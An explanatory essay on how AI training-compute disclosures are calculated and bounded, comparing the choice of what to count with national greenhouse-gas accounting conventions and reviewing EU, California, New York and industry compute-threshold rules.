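# What AI compute disclosures count, and how reporting boundaries can understate development effort

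## What a compute disclosure measures and what it can leave out

A compute disclosure is a developer's statement of how much calculation went into making an AI model. Developers publish these figures in technical papers and in the model cards released with their models. In the European Union, makers of the largest models must calculate one to know whether extra legal duties apply to them. The figure depends heavily on the reporting boundary, the rule that decides which activities count toward the total. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it paid for the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data,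 basic research and other work. A total for the final runs and a total for the whole budget could both be accurate, yet they would differ by a factor of ten.

### Counting FLOP

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP here means a total number of operations, while a chip's speed is a rate, given in FLOP per second. Developers estimate the total in one of two ways instead of counting each operation, and the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) has worked examples of both.

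One way starts from the model. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most such models

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on. The derivation of the six is in Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. For each token the model first makes a prediction (the forward pass), which costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Then comes the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. It costs about twice as much, so four operations more. The Commission's example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

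6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

This formula is a decent approximation, but it leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so for them P should include only the parameters active for a given token.

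The other way starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, the share of that peak which the work achieved. In the Commission's example, the model card states 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The Commission assumes a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and utilisation of 50%:

370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

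Chip-hours are easy to log, but utilisation is less certain. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for training language models, and over that range the same 370,000 chip-hours yield between 2.6 × 10^23 and 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The peak speed also needs care, because it roughly doubles each time the developer halves the number of bits per number.

The two methods agree fairly well when developers know all the inputs. Across 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is small beside the tenfold gap in OpenAI's spending. A dispute over a compute figure may therefore be about the reporting boundary, even if it looks like a dispute over arithmetic. Someone has to decide which tokens belong in D and which chip-hours belong in N × L before applying either formula.

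Chip-hours and the parameter formula tend to miss different things. Chip-hours count everything that ran on the machines, whether or not it was useful. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025), a study of training with low-precision numbers, includes in its hours the time its machines took to start up and the computation lost when they failed, which the parameter formula would have missed. But a developer has no chip-hour log for a model that it only queries on another company's machines, and chip-hours alone do not show how much compute each technique used. The parameter formula can assign operations to each stage of training, but only if whoever applies it includes that stage.

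### The work in order

The table lists the stages of a development project roughly in the order they occur. Several accounting rules depend on the last column.

| Stage | What the compute does | Does it change the released model's parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | Trains many small models to find which designs, data and settings are worth using at full size | No |
| Failed or abandoned runs | Trains models that break down, disappoint or never reach release | No |
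| Data generation | Runs an existing model to write text, problems or solutions for the new model to learn from (synthetic data) | Only through the data |
| Teacher models | Trains a model, usually a larger one, whose outputs the new model learns to imitate (distillation) | Only through the outputs |
| Pre-training | Teaches the model to predict a very large body of data | Yes |
| Reward models | Trains a separate model to score answers | Only through the scores |
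| Reinforcement learning | Generates attempts at tasks (rollouts), scores them, and adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well | Yes, in the adjusting |
| Evaluation | Runs the model on tests of ability and safety | No |

The final training run consists of pre-training and post-training. Post-training is the later training of the same model, and includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on chosen examples. Most of the rows are outside the final training run.

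Real projects are less orderly than the table. For instance, failed runs rarely all come before the successful one. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* lists failed runs separately. It reports 11,162 GPU-hours (hours on one chip) for experiments on the paper's own designs, 1,395 for baselines, and 886 for runs that diverged, meaning that training became unstable and the model stopped learning properly. Preliminary experiments and ideas that never reached the paper used further hours, which it does not itemise, so readers can learn how much compute the main results took but not how much the whole project took.

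Stages also overlap. Erben and colleagues describe how the Allen Institute for AI tuned Tülu 405B to give answers that people prefer. A pool of outside models and an earlier version of Tülu wrote answers to a set of prompts, another capable model graded them, and the institute then trained Tülu on pairs of better and worse answers. This process combines elements of data generation, teaching and reward modelling. Erben and colleagues estimate that the training on those pairs, including the earlier version's part in it, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly five orders of magnitude less than the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the original model. Their estimate leaves out the compute that the outside models used to write and grade the answers.

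Careless counting can cause the largest errors in reinforcement learning, because generating an attempt and learning from it are separate computations. AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself to play Go above human level, is an old but clear example. According to Erben and colleagues, the search that produced each move in its practice games took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training would therefore capture less than one five-hundredth of the computation. Language models learn somewhat differently, and the ratio need not carry over to them. But the example shows that people who agree to report compute for the "final training run" can still disagree about what it includes.

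### What people use the figure for

People want compute figures for at least three purposes, and much of the disagreement about reporting boundaries comes from treating those purposes as one.

The most formal purpose of a compute disclosure is to trigger legal duties. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act's term "cumulative" includes some work beyond the final run, such as generating private synthetic data. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A legal trigger needs a rule that every provider can apply early and in the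 same way. A provider has two weeks to notify once it knows that the model will exceed the threshold, and Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows this one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins. High precision matters less, and the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would still leave a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP above the threshold, though it could determine whether a model at 9 × 10^24 is counted as exceeding it.

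The legal threshold also uses compute as a proxy for what a model can do. There is good evidence that the two are connected. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which larger training runs go with better text prediction. The connection is looser for any particular task, and it shifts over time as developers find ways to get the same performance from less compute. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". A threshold can therefore remain clear as a rule while the level of capability it corresponds to changes. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months. The threshold dates from 2023, and the Commission had not committed to changing it, although experts and EU governments had urged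 an update.

The remaining purpose is to show how much effort or money development took. This can mean what the first developer spent to reach a result, or what a rival would spend to repeat it. The first developer's total should include experiments and dead ends. Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns from the leaders what works could skip much of the exploration and reach the result for a fraction of the original cost, so a figure close to the final run may be a better guide to what a rival would spend.

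Spending does not convert to FLOP at a fixed rate. Denain and Wu warn that their figures are for spending, and that research usually uses chips less efficiently than a final run does, because of waiting, debugging and failed jobs. If, for illustration, final runs achieved 40% utilisation and everything else 20%, on the same chips at the same price, then final runs that took a tenth of the spending would account for about 18% of the FLOP. OpenAI's final runs may well have been a larger share of its FLOP than of its compute spending.

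A reporting boundary that suits one of these purposes can mislead when used for another. If a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into a single mixture of experts, the development effort totals 10^26 FLOP. That sum probably overstates the combined model's capability, since the model mostly draws on abilities its parts already had. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest using the largest single figure, 10^25, as the default, but they concede that a developer could exploit this to hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

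Safety testing raises a similar problem. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) observe that policymakers use both cost and compute as proxies for capability and risk. One of the paper's aims is a standard that does not discourage developers from managing risk responsibly. If the compute used to test a model for dangerous behaviour pushed it towards a legal threshold, the developer would have a reason to test less. That is a sensible reason to leave evaluation out of a legal count, but it does not justify leaving it out of an account of what development cost, because the chips still ran and somebody paid for them.

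A figure can therefore understate effort without anyone having misreported anything. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026), which describes a small research project on adapting image-recognition models, reports GPU-hours both for the final runs behind its main results and for the whole project. The final runs took less than 15% of the total. The rest went to preliminary experiments, developing the method and ablations, which are trial runs that remove one component to see what it contributes. Both figures are calculated on the assumption that the chips ran at full utilisation throughout, so neither is exact. If the paper had reported only the final runs, correctly labelled, a reader who took that figure for the whole project would have underestimated the total by a factor of more than six.

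## How managed-land and offset rules lower the emissions countries report

Countries face a similar difficulty when they report greenhouse gases. Each compiles a national inventory of the emissions and removals that people cause on its territory, which other governments use to judge whether it is keeping its climate pledges. Burning coal is clearly a human activity, but forests are harder to classify because trees absorb carbon dioxide (CO2) whether or not anyone planted them. The choice of how much of that uptake countries may count as their own changes the worldwide total by several billion tonnes of CO2 a year.

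Countries can also buy offsets, which count toward their targets, and they exclude fuel for international shipping and aviation from their national totals. These conventions are public, and a country that follows them has reported correctly.

### The managed-land rule

Under the inventory guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, a country designates some of its land as managed, meaning land where people intervene for production, ecological or social purposes (Melo, Rossi and colleagues, 2026, *The LULUCF Data Hub*; LULUCF stands for land use, land-use change and forestry). Managed land includes timber plantations, but it can also include nature reserves and forests where the authorities do little except fight fires. The country counts all emissions and removals on managed land as human-caused and leaves unmanaged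 land out of the inventory.

When countries count all emissions and removals on managed land, they include many that management did not cause. *Harmonising the land-use flux estimates of global models and national inventories* (Grassi, Schwingshackl and colleagues, 2023) describes the three kinds of effect that the guidelines distinguish. Direct human effects come from clearing, planting, harvesting and other management. Indirect human effects come from environmental changes that people have caused: extra CO2 makes plants grow faster, nitrogen pollution fertilises them, and warming alters the growing season. Natural effects include year-to-year variation in the weather and ordinary fires and pests. Most inventories count nearly all of these effects on managed land, although Canada and Australia include the indirect effects only in part. A country can therefore report removals from a reserve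 where nobody has felled a tree for a century, simply because the trees are responding to CO2 emitted around the world.

An invented country shows what this does to a total. Suppose it emits 100 million tonnes of CO2 a year from fossil fuels. Clearing forest releases another 10 million, and replanted forest absorbs 15 million. A large nature reserve absorbs 30 million and a remote northern forest 20 million, in both cases only because of the extra CO2 in the air. The net total, in millions of tonnes, then depends on the boundary:

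Direct effects only: 100 + 10 − 15 = 95

With the reserve as managed land: 95 − 30 = 65

With the northern forest as well: 65 − 20 = 45

The atmosphere receives the same amount of CO2 in all three cases. Designating more land as managed lowers the reported total only while that land absorbs more CO2 than it releases. If the northern forest burned, its emissions would count too.

Countries decide for themselves which land counts as managed. Melo and colleagues put the managed share of forest at 99% in the European Union, 97% in the United States, 82% in Russia, 62% in Canada and about 50% in Brazil, where managed forest includes protected Indigenous lands in the Amazon. The managed share does not fully show what a country has counted. Colombia and Ecuador, for example, treat all their land as managed but count removals from only part of their forest.

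The rule has a good practical basis. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, countries agreed to count "direct human-induced effects", according to *High uncertainty in climate impact of global forests*, a summary from PEER, a network of European environmental research centres. The IPCC then recognised that inventory methods could not isolate these effects. A forest survey typically measures how much wood the same plots have gained over some years, but not how much of the gain came from thinning the stand and how much from extra CO2 or a run of wet summers. Satellites have the same limitation. A computer model can separate the causes by simulating the forest with and without the rise in CO2, but the answer depends on the model. A country can at least map its managed land and let others check the map.

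However, counting forest growth that would have happened without any climate measures makes the inventory a worse guide to what a country has done. Grassi and colleagues say that inventories are primarily a way to monitor the effect of each country's measures.

### The gap with global models

The scientists who estimate how land use affects the climate use a narrower definition. Their bookkeeping models follow land that people have cleared, harvested or replanted, and apply standard rates of growth and decay to the carbon on it. These models count direct human effects and treat the response to extra CO2 as part of a natural sink, which other models estimate separately. (A sink absorbs more CO2 than it releases, and a source does the reverse.)

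The two definitions disagree even about whether land use adds CO2 to the air. For 2000 to 2020, Grassi and colleagues found that bookkeeping models showed a net source of 4.8 billion tonnes a year, while the inventories together showed a net sink of 1.9 billion. That is a gap of 6.7 billion tonnes. To test whether definitions explained it, they took 16 vegetation models, which simulate how plants respond to their surroundings, and estimated how much CO2 managed forests absorb because of environmental change. The answer was 6.4 billion tonnes a year. Adding that sink to the bookkeeping result gives

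4.8 − 6.4 = −1.6 billion tonnes,

which is within 0.3 billion of the inventories.

This is strong evidence that definitions matter, but the adjustment probably explains less of the gap than the close fit suggests. Only about 3.5 billion tonnes of the original gap was on forest land. Another 2.4 billion came from deforestation, where the models show higher emissions than countries do, and the treatment of standing forest does not explain that difference. The adjustment of 6.4 billion therefore exceeds the forest gap by 2.9 billion, and this excess happens to cancel most of the disagreement elsewhere. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that after the adjustment, the models often show a larger sink than the inventories.

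More recent data match less closely. Melo and colleagues, in a preprint released for public review in February 2026, compare averages for 2001 to 2023 and find a source of 4.7 billion tonnes in the models and a sink of 3.4 billion in the inventories. That gap of 8.1 billion tonnes falls to 1.8 billion once the definitions match. The models' figure has barely changed since the 2023 study, but the inventories' sink has grown by 1.5 billion tonnes. Revised reporting probably accounts for much of that growth, because 78 countries had by then submitted detailed tables under the Paris Agreement's new rules, and the forest sink in the inventories is roughly constant over two decades. Many national series are also incomplete, and the researchers filled 39% of the database by interpolation or extrapolation.

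An anonymous referee of *The LULUCF Data Hub* cautioned in September 2026 that agreement at the global level may come partly from regional differences that cancel out, and that the remaining gap suggests definitions are not the whole explanation. The referee also warned against treating the inventories as the true values by which to judge the models. In 19 countries, both of the independent datasets that Melo and colleagues translated still differ from the inventory by more than 100 million tonnes a year. Definitions seem to explain most of the global gap, but whether they explain a particular country's gap has to be checked separately.

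*Improving land-use emission estimates under the Paris Agreement*, a comment by Grassi, Peters and colleagues published in *Nature Sustainability* in May 2025, puts the gap at about 7 billion tonnes a year, equivalent to 20% of global fossil CO2 emissions. These figures come from a summary by LMU, the Munich university where two of the researchers work, titled *Scientists highlight mismatch in land-use emissions estimates* (2025).

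### Why the definition matters for targets

This difference in definitions matters mainly when governments compare inventories with global benchmarks, such as the year by which the world must reach net-zero CO2 emissions, because the models behind those benchmarks use the narrower definition. It matters much less when inventories are used only to compare a country with its own past.

Gidden, Gasser and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning climate scenarios to emissions inventories shifts global benchmarks*, recalculated the benchmarks using the inventories' definition. They started with 1,202 pathways that the IPCC had assessed, each a modelled future of energy and land use, of which 914 had enough land data to convert. For each of these, they used a model of the land carbon cycle to estimate the indirect removals that inventories would count, then subtracted those removals from the pathway's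 emissions.

When emissions are counted as national inventories define them, pathways that limit warming to 1.5 °C reach net zero one to five years earlier. For 2 °C pathways, the shift ranges from one year later to seven years earlier. Emissions must fall by a further 3 to 6 percentage points between 2020 and 2030, and cumulative emissions before net zero are 15–18% lower. The temperature outcome of each pathway is unchanged. A country that measures itself by its inventory has to reach net zero sooner to match what the models assumed, but as Gidden and colleagues point out, this does not mean the world has lost five years to get there.

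The reason is double counting. When climate scientists calculate how much warming a tonne of CO2 will cause, they already assume that forests and other land will absorb some of it. A country that claims the same absorption as its own removal uses it a second time, to cancel out other emissions. If the world reached net zero on this basis, it would still be adding CO2 faster than the calculation behind the target allowed. In *Mind the gap* (2023), a press release from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, where several of the researchers work, Gasser warns that without adjustments "countries could appear in a better position than they actually are".

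The advantage may also not last, because the extra growth weakens if the world cuts emissions and atmospheric CO2 stabilises. In the 1.5 °C pathways, the difference between the two definitions shrinks almost to nothing in the 2050s to 2060s. In about a quarter of the 1.5 °C and 2 °C pathways, land is a net source by 2100 under the inventories' definition. If a country had relied on passive growth to meet its target, its reported emissions could then rise even if its land management had not changed.

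In *Addressing challenges in the land sector under the Paris Agreement*, Coetzee, Forner and colleagues report concern among scientists that governments may be overstating land sinks in their accounting, and so hiding how fast fossil emissions must fall.

### The case for translation

Many of the people who compile the figures say that neither side has made a mistake. IPCC (2024), the report of a July 2024 expert meeting in Ispra, Italy, compares the two definitions to languages. Each is valid for its own purpose, neither is superior, and comparing figures requires translating between them. The meeting brought together 111 experts from 46 countries, many of whom had never worked with the other community, and one said it should have been held 15 years earlier.

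Melo and colleagues translate the models' results in two steps. They first sort the results into the categories that countries use, such as forest and deforestation. They then add the natural sink on the land that each country treats as managed, which requires a map of managed forest. Most developing countries had no such map available, so they treated large undisturbed forests there as unmanaged and the rest as managed. The accuracy of a translated figure is therefore limited by the information about where each country drew its boundary.

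Modellers translate their results to match the inventories' definition, because they can split their results by cause and inventory compilers cannot. Countries have also negotiated their inventory rules, and some participants at the Ispra meeting wanted an assurance that it would not change them. The IPCC report recommends publishing the original and translated results side by side. According to Melo and colleagues, the outline of the IPCC's next major assessment already specifies estimates consistent with the inventories' definition.

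Some people at Ispra doubted that the mismatch matters much in practice. They argued that countries would still reduce climate change considerably if they met their targets under the inventories' definition, and that they are currently not close to doing even that. Others replied that the mismatch matters a great deal for some countries, which could already count as climate neutral while emitting significant amounts of fossil CO2.

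The case for translation seems partly right. Translation answers the charge that a country is cheating by following the guidelines, and it makes comparisons with global pathways fair. This was badly needed because the first Global Stocktake, the review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement, did not explicitly consider countries' targets for land, as the data were not comparable, according to *Land remains a blind spot in tracking progress under the Paris Agreement* (2025), a research summary from the IAMC, a consortium of climate modellers. But passive growth is still not the result of a country's effort, so anyone who wants to know what a country has done about its emissions needs the direct effects as a separate figure, even when the global totals match.

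### Offsets and corresponding adjustments

The managed-land rule changes a country's inventory, but buying offsets does not. An offset credit certifies that a project elsewhere has avoided or removed one tonne of CO2, or the equivalent in another gas. A country that buys credits still reports everything it emitted on its own territory, but it may subtract the credits when it separately calculates progress towards its target. The Ispra report makes the same distinction between "reporting" in an inventory and "accounting" towards a target.

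Suppose country A emits 100 million tonnes and has a target of 90 million. It pays for a project in country B and receives 10 million credits. B emits 50 million tonnes after the project. If A subtracts the credits and B also keeps the benefit of its lower emissions, their balances add up to

90 + 50 = 140 million tonnes,

although the two countries emitted 150 million.

Article 6 of the Paris Agreement allows countries to trade reductions in this way. The rules governments adopted in Glasgow in 2021 address the double counting with a corresponding adjustment, in which the buyer subtracts the traded tonnes from its balance and the seller adds them to its own. This raises B's balance to 60 million and returns the sum to 150 million. The inventories still show 100 million for A and 50 million for B.

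The adjustment covers only credits that the selling government has authorised for such uses. A company can buy credits without this authorisation on the voluntary market to support a claim that it is carbon neutral, and the country hosting the project may count the same reduction towards its own target.

Corresponding adjustments determine who may count a reduction, but they do not establish that it happened. The number of credits a project earns depends on a baseline, an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. Nobody can observe those emissions, and sellers gain from a high estimate. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed article in *Nature Communications*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects with 51 studies of similar measures that had not earned credits. The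 projects had issued credits for almost a billion tonnes, about a fifth of all credits issued by then. Probst and colleagues estimate that less than 16% of the projects' credits represented real reductions. Projects to destroy HFC-23, an industrial greenhouse gas, had the highest share, at 68%, while wind power and improved forest management showed no statistically significant reduction.

Most of these credits came from programmes older than Article 6 trading, so the share may not hold there. If it did, A's 10 million credits would represent at most 1.6 million tonnes of real reductions. B would still have to add the full 10 million tonnes to its balance, and would have to cut emissions further if its target were demanding. If the target were loose, B could absorb the adjustment without further cuts, and A would have met its own target with almost no benefit to the climate.

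### Fuel for international transport

National totals exclude emissions from fuel used for international flights and voyages. The country that supplies the fuel reports them on a separate line. A voyage may involve a ship from one country, fuel from another and cargo for several more, and governments have not agreed on how to divide its emissions. This fuel produces about 3% of the world's fossil CO2 emissions, which a sum of national totals will miss unless the separate lines are added.

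### Matching the conventions to omissions in compute

Countries decide which land counts as managed, and AI developers likewise decide which compute to include in the totals they report. Counting more forest usually lowers a country's net emissions, because the forest's removals are subtracted, whereas counting more work can only raise a developer's total, because all computation adds FLOP. Apart from estimation errors, a compute figure therefore understates effort only when it leaves something out.

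Land reporting also has plain omissions, which are a closer parallel to AI developers leaving experiments out of their compute totals. Drained peat releases CO2 for years, yet only 23% of countries in Melo and colleagues' database have figures for organic soils, the category that includes peat. Some of the other countries have little peat, and some lack the data. Where a country does have drained peat, leaving it out lowers the total the country reports.

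The justification for the managed-land rule does not apply well to compute disclosures. A forest survey cannot show why a tree grew, but a developer generally knows which jobs it ran and what they were for, even if its logs do not divide the chip-hours neatly. The method of converting between reporting boundaries applies better. Researchers could convert the land models' results because the models separate direct and indirect effects. Similarly, a reader can convert even an accurate compute total from one boundary to another only if the developer has also given separate figures for the stages.

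| Climate convention | AI omission it most resembles | Where the pairing fails |
|---|---|---|
| Managed land: a country decides which land to count | Leaving out experiments and failed runs, when a developer decides that they do not belong to the model | The country lowers its total by counting more land that absorbs CO2. Compute has no negative entries, so the developer can lower its total only by counting less. |
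| Missing land categories, such as drained peat | Leaving out the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning | Many countries lack the measurements. The developer ran the attempts and can usually estimate their compute. |
| Offsets: a country subtracts bought credits when it measures progress towards its target | Leaving out the compute behind synthetic data or a teacher model from another company | Credits leave the inventory intact, whereas this omission makes the disclosed total itself smaller. A credit also stands for emissions that somebody claims to have avoided, while the other company's computation did take place. |
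| Corresponding adjustments: the seller adds back what the buyer subtracts | Leaving out a teacher model's compute because its maker has already reported it | Each traded tonne moves from one balance to another. One teacher can serve many students, so no single transfer shows how much of its compute belongs with each. |
| International transport fuels: countries report them outside national totals | Leaving out work on rented machines | Countries put the fuel on a separate line, so readers can add it back. A developer that simply leaves out rented compute gives them nothing to add. |

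## The case for counting only the training of the released model

When a compute figure is used as a proxy for a released model's capabilities, there is a good argument for counting only the training that produced that model. *Measuring Training Compute*, a May 2024 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, includes rules based on this argument. The Forum is an industry body of large AI developers, so the companies behind the rules would also have to follow them.

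The brief responds to proposals that tie safety measures to the size of a training run. The Forum would prefer thresholds based directly on capabilities, but treats compute as a useful proxy until those are ready. Even as a proxy, it says, compute could be just one of several triggers for testing a model directly.

### Rules for a narrow count

Of the Forum's exclusions, the one for discarded versions and branches matters most for development effort. A branch is a variation on a model that the developer trains separately to see how it turns out. If the developer abandons the branch, the Forum doesn't count the operations used to train it, because information from it is "not explicitly included in the final model".

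Suppose a training run becomes unstable after 6 trillion tokens. The developer returns to a copy of the model saved at 5 trillion, changes a setting and continues to 10 trillion. The chips have processed 11 trillion tokens, but the released model has learned from only 10 trillion. The brief does not discuss this case, though its rule would presumably exclude the abandoned trillion. Someone using the parameter formula would enter 10 trillion, while someone working from chip-hours would have to subtract about 9%.

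The Forum also excludes calculations that a developer repeats to save memory. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later, a technique called gradient checkpointing. The repeated calculations replace stored results and do not make the model more capable.

This exclusion can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Recalculating everything would require a second forward pass, which adds about two operations per parameter for each token to the usual six. A model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP under the usual formula would then take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations on the chips. If the repeated operations counted, two developers with identical models could fall on opposite sides of a 10^26 threshold because one had chips with more memory. The Forum's rule seems clearly right for a measure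 of capability.

Under the rules, every numerical operation counts as one, whatever its precision, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers does not in itself lower the count. Developers may use either the parameter formula or chip time. The Forum describes the second method as chip-days multiplied by the chip's peak speed, and does not mention utilisation. Taken literally, this gives an upper bound. At 40% utilisation, it would be two and a half times the number of operations performed. The upper bound is still useful as a first check, because a developer whose upper bound is below the threshold does not need a finer calculation.

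The Forum accepts approximations if together they change the total by less than 5%. Its examples are small parts of the network, such as the gating that chooses between experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The European Commission's limit is much looser, at 30%. The short formula's 6% shortfall for Llama 3.1 405B would slightly exceed the Forum's limit.

The rules can also produce the larger number. If a developer combines several separately trained models and then trains the result further, the Forum treats it as one model "with all the resulting computation". The ten models that Erben and colleagues would by default report as 10^25 FLOP would count as at least 10^26 if they were combined in this way. A chat model and a safety filter that were never trained together count separately, even if users only use them as one product.

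The remaining rule determines which models a developer reports. Developers often make many variants of one foundation model, the general model produced by pre-training. If several variants exceed a threshold, the Forum would require developers to report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months. It argues that assessing every variant would be extremely expensive and add little information. Suppose a developer spends 10^26 FLOP on pre-training and then 10^25 on each of five variants. It would report 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, although it used 1.5 × 10^26 in total.

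This rule is harder to defend as a guide to capability. The Forum acknowledges that variants may have qualitatively different capabilities, and it would let developers identify the "best" variant by benchmarks or by their overall judgement. But the best variant overall may not be the best at, say, finding software vulnerabilities. A developer could report other variants that deserve attention, but would not have to.

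The brief has no rule for synthetic data, teacher models or rollouts. This gap was smaller in 2024 than it is now. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of total training compute, according to a joint post by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter.

### Why the rest would be noise

Two developers could release identical models even if one found the design at the first attempt and the other abandoned fifty versions on the way. The models would have the same capabilities and pose the same risks, so a compute figure used as a proxy for capability should be the same for both. It is the same if each developer counts only the training of the released model. If they include the abandoned versions, the second developer's figure is higher because it was less lucky or less skilled, and a regulator learns nothing about the model from that difference.

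In a large laboratory, this noise could hide the differences between models. Suppose a company uses 10^27 FLOP on research and development in a year and releases two models, a flagship trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a small model trained with 10^24. Counting the year's research and development toward both models would give them almost the same figure and put both above a 10^26 threshold, although the flagship took 200 times as much compute to train.

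A narrow count also makes comparison easier. Epoch AI estimates a model's compute by adding pre-training and post-training, and leaves out other uses such as generating synthetic data. If a developer reports on the same basis, readers can compare its figure with those estimates. The joint post lists two further advantages of training compute, which are that developers roughly allocate it before training begins and that others can audit it afterwards. It also suggests using the figure to identify models that deserve scrutiny, rather than to predict precisely what they can do.

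But the same post is largely a warning about what the narrow count misses. Epoch AI and its co-writers argue that distillation, synthetic data and reward models all affect what a model can do, and that the sum of pre-training and post-training compute may come to cover a shrinking part of what drives capability. They do not think that adding the missing compute would fix the measure, because researchers poorly understand how much each kind contributes. This partly supports the narrow view, since counting more activities does not automatically make a better proxy. The same problem affects the narrow count, which adds pre-training to reasoning training as if a FLOP of each had the same effect. Epoch AI and its co-writers think reasoning training has recently yielded far more capability per FLOP.

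Counting only the released model's training is also more practical, because a developer needs just the model's size, the number of training tokens and a record of post-training. Reporting all development compute would require records from every research team and a way to decide which model each job was for.

A narrow figure also reveals less, because it shows only the scale of one run. An itemised account of experiments could show rivals which ideas a company was pursuing and how heavily it was investing in them. This is a fair reason not to publish such an account, but a weaker reason not to compile one, because a developer could give the details to a regulator in confidence. California already has a confidential channel for assessments of the risks from companies' internal use of their models.

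### Laws that draw a similar line

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". According to the copy of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, this total must cover the first training run, as well as any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant changes that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

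This definition covers roughly the final training run, but its wording is open to dispute. "Shall include" sets a minimum, so other compute could count too. The definition does not mention synthetic data or teacher models, and it includes reinforcement learning but does not specify whether rollouts count. It also lacks the Forum's exclusions. A developer that recalculated intermediate results might use 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a model when the usual formula gives 9 × 10^25. The developer could give a good reason for reporting the lower figure, but a regulator could reply that it had trained the model "using" the higher one.

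SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The narrow count does well on the first two criteria, since a company can plan the size of its main run but cannot know in advance how many experiments will fail. It only partly meets the third, because an outsider who knows the model's size and training data can check the main run but would need the developer's records to confirm that the developer had discarded a branch.

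Under SB 53, a model's training compute determines whether its developer must publish a transparency report, but the report does not have to include that figure, so the public may never see it. The required items include the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

New York initially took a different approach. The first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act combined the 10^26 threshold with a test of "compute cost". *RTFB*, a commentary written before Governor Hochul signed the bill, describes this as the published market price of cloud compute, as reasonably assessed by whoever does the training. A separate clause covered models distilled from a frontier model, according to a client alert on the legal site JD Supra. Hochul signed the first version on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according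 to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The amending bill, S. 8828, which the New York State Senate has published in full, removed both the cost test and the distillation clause. It repeals the earlier article and replaces it with definitions that repeat California's counting sentence. The new definitions don't mention compute cost, so it no longer matters whether that term meant the cost of the final training run alone. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms both removals.

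A similar counting sentence appears in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. The table compares the texts.

| Text | Compute test for a model | Clause on distilled models | Which frontier developers count as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | None | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act as first signed | More than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million | Covers a distilled model whose compute cost exceeds $5 million | More than $5 million in compute on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total |
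| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 operations | None | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | More than 10^26 operations | None | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |

Suppose one company trains a teacher model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and another spends $30 million on 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a student on the teacher's outputs. New York's original law would have covered the student because it was distilled from the teacher, without anyone having to add up the teacher's compute. The amended law drops the distillation clause and appears to exclude the student, since the student's own training is well below the threshold and the sentence on counting compute does not mention a teacher. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, describes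 the amendment as an effort to bring the two states' laws together. The amendment does not show that legislators judged the teacher's compute irrelevant.

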